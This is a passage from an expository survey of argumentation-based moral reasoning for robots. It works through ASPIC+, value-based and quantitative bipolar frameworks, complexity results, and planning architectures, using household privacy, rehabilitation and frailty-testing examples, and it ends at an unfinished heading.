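The program tries each rule on each person. Rule r1 applies to A and yields a privacy concern. Rule r2 then combines this concern with the premise about A's privacy to yield the privacy argument, which concludes that the robot should not tell. Rule r4 applies to B and yields the autonomy argument for telling. It yields nothing for A, because A passes the autonomy threshold but would not receive the information. Rule r3 yields nothing because its conditions are not met.

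Each argument takes the weight of its moral premise, so the privacy argument has a weight of 3 and the autonomy argument a weight of 2. Their conclusions contradict each other, so each rebuts the other. An attack succeeds unless the attacker is weaker than its target, so the privacy argument defeats the autonomy argument but is not defeated by it. With no defeater, the privacy argument enters the grounded extension in the first round. No accepted argument defends the autonomy argument against it, so the autonomy argument is left out and the robot does not tell B.

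Small changes in the table can change the result. If B's autonomy had a weight of 3, the two arguments would defeat each other, neither would enter the grounded extension, and the robot would have no verdict. If the weight were 4, the robot would tell.

### What A's consent changes

Suppose A agrees that B may know, and the robot replaces "A has not consented" with "A has consented". The robot's decision then reverses. This follows from the definitions given by Marcos-Vidal and colleagues, who include the rule for consent but only work through the refusal.

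Rule r3 now yields a third argument, the consent argument, whose conclusion is that r2 does not apply to A. This undercuts the privacy argument, and would do so even if that argument's weight were 300. Nothing attacks the consent argument, so it enters the grounded extension in the first round. The privacy argument was the only one that defeated the autonomy argument, so the consent argument defends the autonomy argument, which enters in the second round. The third round adds nothing, and the robot tells B. The pattern is the same as in the vacuuming example, with consent in place of the baby's absence.

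A's consent removes a reason against telling B but doesn't add a reason to tell. If A consented and B's autonomy had a weight of only 1, that weight would fall below the threshold, and the program would have no argument for or against telling. The robot would then be free to tell B but have no stored reason to do so. This seems the right way to represent consent. If a designer instead treated A's consent as a reason for telling, it would need a weight, and at a weight of 2 it would be outweighed by the privacy concern that A had waived.

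If someone deletes "A has not consented" without replacing it and runs the program again, the robot still refuses, because none of the four rules uses that entry. Rule r2 stays in force because there is no record that A has consented. The program therefore makes a closed-world assumption about consent, treating it as absent unless recorded, even though the designers stored the negative fact explicitly. Someone reading the axioms could easily mistake that entry for one of the robot's reasons.

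The opposite error is to add "A has consented" without deleting the old entry. Rule r3 would still work and the robot would tell B, but the robot would also have two contradictory axioms, which no argument can attack.

### Reasons that the program never adds up

The household framework takes its moral theory from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On his contractualist view, an action is permissible if people can justify it to one another by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. An objection counts only if it is personal (it concerns the interests of someone affected), individual (it comes from one person's standpoint, without summing over a group) and generic (anyone in the same position could raise it).

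The framework's rules reflect these conditions. Each argument normally contains one moral premise about one person. The privacy rule applies only to the owner of the information, so B cannot object on A's behalf. The premises refer to widely shared values, such as privacy, not personal quirks. No rule may use "tell" or "do not tell" as a premise, so the verdict cannot be used as a reason for itself.

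The most controversial consequence is that the number of people does not affect the decision. If five people ask about the cigarette, each with an autonomy weight of 2, the program builds five arguments for telling, and the privacy argument, with a weight of 3, defeats each one separately. A program that added the weights would get 10 in favour and 3 against, and would tell everyone.

Comparing objections individually, without adding up their weights, protects one person with a serious objection from a crowd with trivial ones. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues give the example of a car that must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and get scratched. They criticise an earlier approach in which each person has a separate framework and the program accepts only what all the frameworks support. The car's owner could then block the swerve, and the program might accept neither action. Comparing the two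 objections directly clearly favours swerving. The rule is harder to defend when the weights are close, because one person's objection with a weight of 3 would still defeat those of a million people with a weight of 2 each.

Comparing A's 3 with B's 2 also assumes that both numbers are on the same scale. If people supply the numbers themselves, they can easily misstate them. B can win by reporting a 4, and A can answer with a 5. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues admit that the link between the ordering of arguments and reasonable rejection is still informal. A's objection is stronger because 3 is more than 2, but B might still reasonably reject the refusal.

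The program makes its decision in a single step, so B cannot reply, for example, that she is pregnant and needs to know whether there has been smoke in the house. Even if she could, her health would not affect the decision until someone added rules for it. The program also does not consider sequences of actions. If B asks whether anybody smoked, then whether it was a guest, then whether it was the neighbour, the robot assesses each answer separately and may identify A by elimination.

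*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes another architecture, Jiminy, which determines what an agent may do by considering arguments from more stakeholders, such as the user, law enforcement and the manufacturer. It can also resolve dilemmas in which every available action breaks some norm. A contractualist would ask why a manufacturer should have a say in what A's partner learns about A. Alcaraz criticises methods of this kind because they often struggle in large, continuous environments where the consequences of an action are unclear.

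### Two alternatives to ASPIC+

Assumption-based argumentation has only one kind of attack. The designer marks certain statements as assumptions and gives each a contrary, and an argument attacks another by deriving the contrary of an assumption the other uses. The rules have no exceptions, so only the assumptions can be attacked. In the smoking example, the privacy rule would need an extra condition, the assumption "A has not waived privacy", whose contrary is "A has consented". Recording A's consent would then defeat the privacy argument, much as the undercut does in ASPIC+. An inspector would also have a single list of everything open to challenge. The basic system has no preferences, however, so it cannot use the 3 and the 2. *ABA+* (2016) adds preferences between assumptions. If an attacker relies on an assumption that ranks below the one it attacks, the attack reverses direction.

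Defeasible logic programming, which Alejandro García and Guillermo Simari set out in 2004, works backwards from a question. To find out whether it should tell B, a program builds an argument for telling, then looks for arguments that defeat it, arguments that defeat those, and so on, forming a tree. An argument is accepted if every argument attacking it is rejected, so an argument with no attackers is always accepted. With A's consent on record, the tree has the autonomy argument at the top, the privacy argument below it and the consent argument at the bottom, so the autonomy argument is accepted. A person can read the tree as the record of a debate that includes only arguments relevant to the question. In an early use of the method in robotics, Edgardo Ferretti and colleagues applied it in 2007 to choosing a small robot's next cleaning task, with both real and simulated robots.

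### When accepted conclusions contradict each other

The conclusions of a conflict-free set of arguments may not make sense together. Caminada and Amgoud (2007) showed in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms* that several leading systems of the time, including the original ASPIC, could accept absurd combinations of conclusions. In their main example, John wears what looks like a wedding ring, so he is presumably married. He also often goes out late with his friends, so he is presumably a bachelor. Two strict rules state that a married man has a wife and that a bachelor has none.

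The argument that John has a wife and the argument that he has none attack each other, so neither is in the grounded extension. But nothing attacks the shorter arguments that John is married and that he is a bachelor, so both are in it. The program therefore yields the conclusion that John is both married and a bachelor, but leaves open whether he has a wife.

Caminada and Amgoud proposed three requirements to exclude such results:

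- Direct consistency: the accepted conclusions never include both a statement and its negation.
- Closure: if a strict rule leads from accepted conclusions to a further one, the program accepts that one too.
- Indirect consistency: no contradiction appears when somebody applies the strict rules to the accepted conclusions.

A system that satisfies the first two also satisfies the third. The original ASPIC was directly consistent but failed the other two tests in John's case. This is a serious fault in a system meant for inspection, because someone who draws the obvious inferences from the accepted conclusions will reach a contradiction, although the program's output contains none.

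Part of the repair is to add the contrapositive of each strict rule, called its transposition. For example, the rule that a married man has a wife yields the rule that a man without a wife is not married. The bachelor argument then extends to "John is not married", which attacks the argument that he is married, and the married argument likewise extends to attack the argument that he is a bachelor. The grounded extension now contains neither "married" nor "bachelor". Preferred extensions need a second change, because "married" and "bachelor" can still defend each other by attacking the conclusions of strict rules. Caminada and Amgoud therefore allow a rebuttal only against the conclusion of a defeasible rule, and ASPIC+ has the same restriction.

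Defeasible logic programming handles the John example because it checks whether two conclusions lead to a contradiction under the strict rules, but it checks only two at a time. Caminada and Amgoud constructed a case in which it accepts four conclusions that together contradict a known fact, although no two of them conflict. A robot could make the same mistake by separately accepting four chores when its battery will last for only three.

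Modgil and Prakken (2018) show in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* that ASPIC+ meets the requirements if the axioms are consistent, the strict rules include their transpositions (or an equivalent), and the preferences are well behaved. Both last-link and weakest-link preferences are well behaved. The disclosure case uses last-link and has no strict rules to transpose, so only the consistency of the axioms still has to be checked. The robot therefore has to replace the old entry about A's consent, because keeping it alongside the new one would make the axioms inconsistent.

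### How long a verdict takes

With twelve arguments, the disclosure case is trivial for a computer. Larger cases depend heavily on which extension the designer has chosen. Dvořák and Dunne, in *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*, survey the cost of deciding whether a given argument belongs to at least one extension, or to all of them:

| Type of extension | In at least one? | In every one? |
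|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P-complete | P-complete |
| Complete | NP-complete | P-complete |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

Problems in P can be solved in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The grounded extension can be computed this quickly because each round of the procedure either adds an argument or ends the procedure, so n arguments need at most about n rounds. NP-complete problems, like graph matching, have answers that are quick to check but can be slow to find, and a hundred arguments have about 10³⁰ subsets to search. coNP-complete problems have counterexamples that are quick to check. Here, a counterexample is a stable extension that leaves the argument out. Preferred extensions are harder still. Even checking a counterexample is hard, because the program has to rule out every larger admissible set.

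These figures assume that the arguments already exist, and building them can take more computation. Suppose a conclusion lies at the end of a chain of 20 steps, with two different rules available at each step. Those 40 rules produce 2²⁰ arguments for the conclusion, over a million. In *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Preferential Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+*, Lehtonen, Odekerken and colleagues avoid listing every argument by working directly with the premises and defeasible rules. They prove that deciding what the grounded extension supports takes polynomial time under last-link, whereas computing the extension is NP-hard under weakest-link.

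Marcos-Vidal and colleagues warn that reasoning in ASPIC+ is computationally hard in general and leave the analysis of their own framework to future work. However, they use the grounded extension with last-link, a combination that can be computed efficiently. Weakest-link would also let a household robot's uncertainty about what it saw weaken its arguments, but efficient computation would no longer be guaranteed.

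Preferences require more computation in assumption-based argumentation. *Declarative Algorithms and Complexity Results for Assumption-Based Argumentation* finds that reversing attacks based on preferences, as *ABA+* does, makes several of the main problems harder. For the version without preferences, the paper translates the task into answer set programming, a type of logic programming with fast general-purpose solvers. This method outperforms the earlier systems.

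Some rules, such as the rule that every person has a mother, generate infinitely many arguments. Xu and Luo (2026), in *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks*, study infinite frameworks in which each argument has finitely many attackers that a program can list. If an argument belongs to the grounded extension, a program can eventually confirm it, but if it does not, the search may never end. For preferred extensions, a program can eventually confirm that an argument belongs to none of them, but it may search forever if the argument belongs to at least one.

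A robot will often have to reach a verdict before it has all the facts. In *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+*, Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues (2025) give algorithms that determine whether further information could still change the verdict and which information is worth finding out. On real-world data, their programs ran fast enough for online use. In the smoking example, the refusal could still change if A has never said whether B may know, so the robot should ask A before giving B a final answer.

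## How are reasons of different strength weighed against each other?

More information cannot settle every conflict between reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, Sarah has promised to visit her mother, but staying at home would be more restful. She knows both facts and still has to decide which matters more. If she is only a little tired, the promise outweighs the benefit of resting. A robot needs a stored equivalent of that judgement. Its designer can rank the rules, rank the values that the arguments promote, or give each argument a number for its strength.

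### Ranking the rules

A ranking of rules needs the least information, because it only determines which of two conflicting rules prevails. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020), a master's dissertation, builds three traditional legal policies for ranking rules into a program. *Lex superior* gives priority to the rule from the higher authority, *lex posterior* to the more recent rule, and *lex specialis* to the more specific one. Suppose a hospital robot has a general instruction to wake patients at seven and a specific one to let the patient in room 4 sleep. Under *lex specialis* it lets her sleep, but under *lex superior* it wakes her if the general instruction came from someone more senior. The designer therefore also has to choose between the policies.

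Joyce's program handles many conflicts at once. It represents each norm as a node, draws a line between any two that conflict, and colours the nodes so that norms of the same colour never conflict. It then adopts the norms of the best-scoring colour and drops the rest. Joyce treats every conflict as mutual, so each adopted norm attacks whatever attacks it, and the adopted set is always admissible in Dung's sense. An extra step adds any leftover norm that conflicts with none of the adopted ones, which makes the set complete.

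To change the policy, a designer only has to change the score. With a ranking, a colour scores one point each time one of its norms outranks a norm it conflicts with. This can go badly wrong. Suppose a household robot has five norms:

- Stay with the baby in the bath (the highest-ranked norm).
- Answer the door at once.
- Keep quiet after ten.
- Vacuum at eleven every night.
- Play music whenever someone asks.

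The baby norm conflicts with the door norm and outranks it. The quiet norm conflicts with vacuuming and with music, and outranks both. One valid colouring puts the baby, vacuuming and music together, and the door and quiet together. Each colour scores a point for every norm that its members outrank, so the first scores one and the second scores two. The robot therefore answers the door and leaves the baby in the bath. Counting points ignores how much each conflict matters, and the colouring ties together two unrelated conflicts. Solving unconnected conflicts separately would prevent this particular result.

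A refinement Joyce calls curtailment keeps a losing norm but gives it an exception. For example, an agent told to work from nine to five and to take lunch from twelve to one works from nine to twelve and from one to five. Joyce tested the versions without curtailment on sets of 16 random norms. They kept about as many norms as a search for the largest conflict-free set, at least when the score favoured the largest colour. The tests measured how many norms were kept and how highly they ranked, not whether an agent following them would behave sensibly.

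A ranking also cannot combine reasons. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) raise this objection to the philosopher John Horty's theory, which orders reasons by priority. Suppose Sarah's promise outranks her tiredness and her wish to avoid her mother's cold, each taken separately. The ranking does not determine whether those two reasons together would excuse her from going.

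### Ranking values for an audience

Two people can agree on every fact and still rank the reasons differently. Bench-Capon argues in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* that in many practical disagreements nobody can prove either side wrong. Argument then serves to persuade, and an argument's strength depends on the social values it advances.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2021), in *Value-based argumentation*, describe frameworks that add two things to Dung's arguments and attacks. Each argument promotes a value, and each audience has its own ordering of the values. An attack succeeds unless the audience prefers the value of the attacked argument:

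```
a defeats b for an audience  if  a attacks b, and
                                 the audience does not rank
                                 b's value above a's value
```

Suppose a robot is leading a patient through a rehabilitation exercise that has begun to hurt. One argument, which promotes health, is to continue because the exercise rebuilds strength. The other, which promotes comfort, is to pause because of the pain. The arguments attack each other, so without values the grounded extension is empty. If the robot uses the ranking of a physiotherapist who puts health above comfort, only the attack on pausing succeeds, and the robot continues. If it uses the ranking of a patient who puts comfort first, it pauses. Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, presents values as a rational ground for choosing between alternatives that are equally tenable in Dung's more abstract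 framework.

Values break most deadlocks of this kind. According to Frolov, in *On the Bench-Capon Value-Based Argumentation Framework*, a given audience has exactly one preferred extension, and a non-empty one, if every cycle of attacks includes arguments for at least two values. To see why, consider an audience that ranks all the values strictly. If every attack in a cycle succeeded, no argument's value could rank above its attacker's. The values would then never rise from one argument to the next, and because the cycle returns to its starting value, they could never fall either, so they would all be the same. A cycle with at least two values must therefore contain an attack that fails.

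The robot cannot both continue and pause, and neither choice is justified under both the physiotherapist's and the patient's ordering of values, so someone has to decide whose ordering counts. The basic framework also allows only one value per argument, though *Preference-based argumentation* (2007) removes this restriction. More seriously, an ordering of values ignores degree. If comfort ranks above health, a slight ache is enough to stop an exercise that would prevent a bad fall. The weights of 3 and 2 in the smoking example do express degree, but that program only compares them in pairs.

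### Adding up numerical strengths

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1, and lets arguments support one another as well as attack. A formula then turns the base scores into final strengths, and the robot takes the option with the highest. Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, use a formula called the quadratic energy model. It first computes an argument's energy E, the total strength of its supporters minus the total strength of its attackers:

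```
if E > 0:   strength = base + (1 - base) × E² / (1 + E²)
if E ≤ 0:   strength = base -      base  × E² / (1 + E²)
```

The fraction determines how far the strength moves from the base score towards 1 or towards 0. An energy of 0.1 moves it about 1% of the way, an energy of 1 moves it halfway, and an energy of 3 moves it 90% of the way. A supporter and an attacker of equal strength cancel out, and an argument with no supporters or attackers keeps its base score. If the graph has no loops, a program can start with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports and work towards the options. This takes time proportional to the number of arguments and links.

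The numbers in this rehabilitation example are invented. "Continue the exercise" has a base score of 0.5, a supporting argument with strength 0.8 (the patient is steady on her feet) and an attacking argument with strength 0.3 (the exercise hurts a little). The rival option, "pause", has a strength of 0.55.

```
E         =  0.8 - 0.3                 =  0.5
continue  =  0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 / 1.25   =  0.6
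```

The robot continues. Then it sees the patient stumble, and this observation, with a strength of 1, attacks the claim that she is steady:

```
steady    =  0.8 - 0.8 × 1 / 2         =  0.4
E         =  0.4 - 0.3                 =  0.1
continue  =  0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 / 1.01   ≈  0.505
```

"Continue" is now below 0.55, so the robot pauses. Nobody had to write a rule that stumbling stops the exercise.

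The example also shows a limit of the formula, because the observation had maximum strength but only halved the strength of the claim it attacked. In this model, an argument's strength can reach 0 only if its base score was already 0. An attack therefore cannot replace an undercut in ASPIC+, which excludes an argument completely. If A's consent to telling B were modelled as an attack of maximum strength, the privacy concern that A had waived would still keep half its strength.

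### A robot between a caregiver and a patient

Civit and colleagues apply the model to a robot that uses standard tests of balance and walking to assess frailty in older adults. When a test goes wrong, the robot must decide whether to repeat it, and the caregiver and patient may disagree. The arguments came from design sessions with health professionals and care recipients, and from observing the robot in use. "Repeat" and "do not repeat" each have a base score of 0.5, and an argument for one option is also an attack on the other.

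In one example, the caregiver wants to repeat failed tests because the robot sometimes measures badly and people deserve a second chance, but the patient is short of time. With every base score at 0.5, "repeat" ends at 0.6 and "do not repeat" at 0.4. Then the patient loses her balance, which activates an argument that she may fall. "Repeat" drops to 0.495 and "do not repeat" rises to 0.505, so the robot changes its decision and does not repeat the test.

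In another example, the patient wants the test repeated for accuracy, a reason with a base score of 0.7. The caregiver objects that too many people are waiting, with a score of 0.9, and the robot does not repeat the test. After several cancellations, the caregiver lowers the objection's score to 0.6, and the robot decides to repeat the test.

Civit and colleagues then ran the program on every combination of active and inactive arguments, with all base scores at 0.5:

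| Who wants to repeat | Combinations | Repeat | Do not repeat | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | All 128 | 1.6% | 92.2% | 6.2% |
| Patient | 120 with a risk of falling | 0% | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Caregiver | All 262,144 | 13.4% | 83.2% | 3.4% |
| Caregiver | 245,760 with a risk of falling | 11.7% | 85.4% | 2.9% |

These are percentages of combinations, not of patients. Any one of four observations activates the risk of falling, so 15 of every 16 combinations include that risk, but many patients at a real clinic might have none of the four.

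The second row shows that once the robot has seen even one sign of risk, it never decides in favour of a patient who wants to repeat a test. At best the result is a tie, which requires that there is only one such sign, that someone is there to watch for falls and that the caregiver doesn't object. The robot could then ask the patient and the caregiver for further arguments.

The sensitivity analysis varied the base score of the fall-risk argument from 0 to 1 for the case where the patient wants the repeat. As the score rose, the robot chose to repeat less often, until it always refused when the risk was present. Under the formula, this happens once the score exceeds 0.5. The default score of 0.5 is therefore exactly at the threshold, although it looks neutral.

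The position of an argument in the graph matters even more than its score. In the case where the caregiver wants the repeat, with all arguments active, each direct link to an option shifted that option's strength by 0.11 to 0.15, while links one step further back shifted it by about 0.01. The patient has three arguments about time: she is in a hurry, she has another appointment, and a relative is waiting. The second and third support the first, which gives the first a strength of 0.75 if nothing attacks them. All three would have contributed 1.5 if they had been attached directly to "do not repeat", so a patient who explains her reason has less influence than one who lists the same points separately.

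This was a case study, not a user trial. The researchers computed the decisions, and no caregiver or patient judged whether they were fair. The robot did not generate explanations of its choices.

### Where the numbers come from

*Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, 2026) reports that in most applications, designers set base scores by rule of thumb or derive them from aggregate data such as votes and product reviews. Neither method captures what matters to the person interacting with the robot.

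People usually find it easier to rank things than to score them. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (Civit, Rago and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes the scores from a ranking. Its example is a robot that feeds someone who cannot eat alone and must choose between a slow and a fast pace. Two of the arguments concern safety, including a small risk of swallowing problems if the robot goes fast. Two others concern relaxation, and two concern enjoyment, such as having more time with a visiting niece.

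The user states which arguments she prefers and which she *much* prefers. Each argument x then has a distance d(x) from the top of the ranking. The top arguments have a distance of 1, each "preferred" step adds 1, and each "much preferred" step adds, for example, 3. If D is the distance of the lowest arguments, the score is:

```
base(x) = low + (high - low) × (D - d(x)) / (D - 1)
```

Suppose the user much prefers safety to relaxation and prefers relaxation to enjoyment, and scores can range from 0.2 to 0.8. The distances are 1, 4 and 5, which give scores of 0.8 for safety, 0.35 for relaxation and 0.2 for enjoyment. "Slow" ends at 0.54 and "fast" at 0.40, so the robot chooses "slow". If every score were 0.5, it would choose "fast" by 0.505 to 0.5.

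The ranking mostly determines the decision, but someone still has to choose the range of scores and the size of a "much preferred" step, and these choices sometimes reverse the decision. The choice of formula can reverse it too. Civit, Rago and colleagues generated 30,000 random rankings and settings and compared the quadratic energy model with two alternatives. It agreed with the Euler-based model in at least 96% of cases, but with DF-QuAD in only 81% to 85%. In DF-QuAD, an attacker with a strength near 1 can reduce its target's strength almost to 0, which makes the attack closer to an undercut. A robot could therefore feed a user at a different pace if an engineer chose another formula, even if the user's ranking stayed the same. The researchers have not yet tested the method with users.

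Another way to obtain the numbers is to estimate them from past decisions. Alcaraz and colleagues add up the weights of the reasons for each option and subtract the weights of the reasons against it. The options with the highest total are permissible. Other considerations can strengthen, weaken or cancel a reason. In their example, you can eat a piece of cake or give it to your niece. You promised your mother that you would eat it yourself (a weight of 2), and you would enjoy it (2). Your niece is hungry (3) and would enjoy it too (2), but she stole a toy earlier, which counts against rewarding her (3). Your mother then releases you from the promise, which cancels that reason, and your niece regrets the theft, which reduces its weight from 3 to 1. Eating the cake scores 2 and giving it away scores 4, so you should give it to her. If your mother had not released you, both options would score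 4 and both would be permissible.

To learn such weights, a genetic algorithm starts with ten candidate sets. It scores each set by how many training cases it produces the right verdict for, then recombines and randomly alters the sets over 100 generations. With 50 considerations and 200 training cases, the learned weights produced the right verdict in 90% to 95% of new cases, depending on the formula for combining weights. Accuracy was about the same when the researchers replaced the verdicts in up to 40% of the training cases with random ones.

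The learned weights account for only part of this accuracy. When the researchers skipped the learning and gave every consideration the same weight, they still got 62% to 73% of the verdicts right, because the structure of the graph is enough to settle many cases. Learning added only 22 to 28 percentage points. The researchers also gave the algorithm that structure, so it didn't have to discover which facts count as reasons. The cases were synthetic, and their "correct" verdicts were computed with a weighing formula of the same kind. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover verdicts that come from weighing, but not that human moral judgements come from weighing. Alcaraz and colleagues state that the method is not ready for real use.

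### Does a number hide a value judgement?

A critic could object that a base score makes a value judgement look like a measurement. If the caregiver's busy morning scores 0.9 and the patient's wish for an accurate result scores 0.7, someone has decided that the clinic's schedule matters more. Civit similarly criticises standard methods in robotics for combining several human values into one quantity and losing the reasoning behind people's preferences. Scoring each argument separately keeps the reasons apart, but each score is still a value judgement.

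The usual reply is that anyone can at least see the number and change it. This reply works well in the clinic example, where the decision reverses when the caregiver's score falls below 0.7. The patient can ask whether the waiting room matters more than her result, and contest the score if it doesn't. It also helps if the robot stores the ranking that the score came from, since "safety matters much more to me than enjoyment" is easier to argue with than 0.8.

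But the reply only covers judgements that are in the scores. With every score at 0.5, the formula and the links in the graph make one sign of a possible fall override the patient's wish to repeat a test, although nobody entered that rule. Someone who read the scores one by one would miss it, and it became visible only when the researchers ran all the combinations. Inspectors therefore need to be able to run the program as well as read it. Changing the scores can also introduce bias. Civit and colleagues consider giving more weight to caregivers' arguments about health, because caregivers have more expertise, but warn that this could systematically favour caregivers at the expense of patients' autonomy.

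Some judgements do not fit into a single number. Baum and colleagues point out that certain reasons silence others instead of outweighing them, and that a designer who used weights anyway might have to make some of them infinite. *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formalises a theory by the philosopher Chris Tucker in which every reason has two weights. Its justifying weight helps to make an action permissible, and its requiring weight helps to make the alternatives impermissible. An action is permissible if, against each alternative, its justifying weight is at least as great as the alternative's requiring weight.

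In Tucker's example, a child is trapped in a burning building, and you could save the child but would be severely burned. Avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 and a requiring weight of 0, while saving the child has 100 of each. You may stay out, because the justifying weight of avoiding the burns (500) is more than the requiring weight of saving the child (100). You may also go in, because the justifying weight of saving the child (100) is more than the requiring weight of avoiding the burns (0). With one number per reason, the rescue would be either required or forbidden unless the numbers were equal. A milder version of this case arises when a tired patient asks a frailty robot to skip a repeat test. Her tiredness may make it acceptable to skip the test without making it wrong to repeat it, and a single base score cannot express that difference.

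## How do explicit reasons come to govern what the robot does?

In the smoking example, the program concludes that the robot should not tell B about the cigarette. But B has just asked, and a loudspeaker or a motor can't carry out the command "do not tell". The robot could stay silent, change the subject or reply that it can't say, but that reply might reveal that there is something to hide.

In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) describe this gap in terms of levels of action. A primitive action is something the agent can do directly, such as dialling a number. A macro action is a longer course of behaviour, made up of primitive actions and the situations they lead to. A macro action type is a category of macro actions, such as "protect privacy". Reasons mostly concern macro action types. Jahn and colleagues cite the philosopher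 Donald Davidson's point that one movement can be described as moving a finger, pulling a trigger and committing murder, and only some of these descriptions matter morally.

A program therefore has to determine which types of action are permissible, and then whether a particular movement will belong to one of those types. The second task is often hard because the answer depends on what other people do. If B walks in while the robot is talking to A about the cigarette, the same sentence becomes a disclosure to B.

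Researchers have tried three ways to make explicit reasons govern a robot's actions. A robot can plan from its stored reasons, it can learn from rewards that depend on them, or a separate reasoning program can limit what a learned agent may do.

### Planning from rules

A planner can start with abstract actions and work down to concrete ones. Sridharan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *REBA*, present their architecture as a conversation between a logician and a statistician. The logician uses answer set programming to reason about rooms, objects and rules. The statistician works with probabilities, and divides each room into small cells. Suppose a robot in an office has to fetch a textbook:

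1. The logician does not know where the book is, but has a default that textbooks are usually in the main library. It plans to go there, grasp the book, return and put it down.
2. For each step, the program "zooms" to the relevant details. While the robot moves to the library, for example, only the cells in the office and the library matter.
3. From these details the program builds a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for choosing actions when neither movement nor perception is reliable. In one worked example, a move to the next cell succeeds with a probability of 0.95. Solving the model yields a policy for the statistician to follow.
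4. The statistician reports the result. If the book was not in the library, the logician treats it as an exception to the default and plans a trip to the auxiliary library, the next most likely place.

Zooming keeps the probability calculations manageable by including only the attributes that matter for the current step. A hundred attributes with two possible values each can combine in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, but if only two of them matter, there are four combinations. In *Integrated Commonsense Reasoning and Deep Learning for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, Mota, Sridharan and Leonardis use a Baxter robot whose built-in motion planner handles the last stage, turning "pick up the blue block" into arm movements.

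The link between the two levels is risky because any statement with a probability above about 90% at the probabilistic level is treated as certain at the logical level. If a plan relies on five independent statements, each with a probability of 0.9, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The robot can withdraw a false belief when a later observation contradicts it, which works well when it is looking for a book but helps less when it wrongly believed that B had left the room.

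Sridharan and colleagues compared the architecture with a planner that used only probabilities. In 15 paired trials among the 15 rooms of a university floor, the probabilistic planner took 1.64 times as long on average. In another 15 paired trials, with a different robot in three rooms, it took 2.3 times as long. People put the object in the first robot's gripper or on top of the second robot, so neither robot had to pick it up. In one trial, a robot sent for crisps came back with chocolates. When told of the mistake, it inferred that someone in the kitchen had given it the wrong bag, and went back for the crisps.

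In simulation, the robot needed far fewer actions with the defaults than without them. The researchers also tried replacing each default with a probability, such as 0.9 that a textbook is in the library. When every object was somewhere unusual, raising this probability made the robot take more actions and fail more often.

### Answers to "why" and "why not"

The rules that produce a plan can also explain it. Many of them state when an action is impossible, such as picking up a block that is below another block. To explain why Sridharan's robot picked up the blue block first, the program looks at the later actions in the plan and finds the conditions that would have prevented them. It keeps any condition that was true before the blue block moved and false afterwards. The program then answers that the robot had to pick up the orange block, which was below the blue one.

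To answer a "why not" question, the program finds the rules that would forbid the proposed action and checks whether their conditions held. When asked why it did not put the blue block on a tennis ball, the robot replies that the ball has an irregular surface. The review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) finds far fewer proposals for explaining plans that were never carried out than for explaining plans that were.

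The program can also trace a belief back through the rules and observations that support it, which form a tree. If several branches support the belief, the 2021 version picks one at random, and Sridharan's later version picks one of the shortest. The person therefore hears only one sufficient reason, and may wrongly expect the robot to drop the belief if that reason turns out to be false.

### Learning new rules

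The robot can add to its rules when an action has an unexpected result. In one example, it fails to pick up a heavy cup and learns that it can't lift heavy objects with a light arm. To find such a rule, the program simulates the action in different starting situations and records which of them conflict with what the robot observed. It summarises the results in a decision tree, turns the branches into candidate rules, and tests those rules on new examples.

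Sridharan removed five rules from the robot's knowledge and ran the learning program 20 times. If extra, irrelevant conditions in a learned rule do not count as errors, 96% of the learned rules were correct and the program recovered 95% of the removed rules. If they do count, the figures drop to 69% and 78%. An extra condition may be harmless in a rule about blocks but would be serious in a rule about people. For example, a privacy rule with the extra condition "it is evening" would not protect A's secrets in the morning.

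The next tests compared the robot with and without the learned rules on 200 planning tasks in real scenes and 200 in simulated ones, with 800 questions for each set. In the table, precision is the share of facts in the robot's answers that belonged there, and recall is the share of facts belonging there that the robot included.

| Measure | Real, without | Real, with | Simulated, without | Simulated, with |
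|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible plans | 40% | 90% | 14% | 30% |
| Correct but longer plans | 11% | 10% | 46% | 70% |
| Incorrect plans | 49% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| "Why" answers, precision | 76.3% | 95.3% | 65.6% | 93.0% |
| "Why" answers, recall | 66.8% | 95.3% | 57% | 93.0% |
| "Why not" answers, precision | 96.6% | 96.6% | 90.5% | 96.4% |
| "Why not" answers, recall | 64% | 100% | 65.2% | 100% |

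The elimination of incorrect plans is impressive, but the baseline was the same program with some of its rules deleted. The comparison shows that the robot can repair gaps in its knowledge, but doesn't show that it plans better than other robots. The designer also wrote the reference answers, and no users judged the explanations.

The program also gradually weakens any learned rule that the robot doesn't use or relearn, and eventually deletes it. This removes useless rules about blocks. But a rule about what to do in a fire should not be deleted just because there has been no fire, so a designer would have to exempt such rules.

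Later work has reused parts of this design. *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) applies the two levels of description to agents that must cooperate without prior coordination. Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, combine answer set programming with the language model GPT-5.1. When their simulated agent is told to "place a fruit on the table" in a kitchen with several kinds of fruit, it uses what it knows about the user's habits to choose one. If it is still unsure, it asks. The agent outperformed baselines that relied on language models alone.

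### From possible plans to permissible ones

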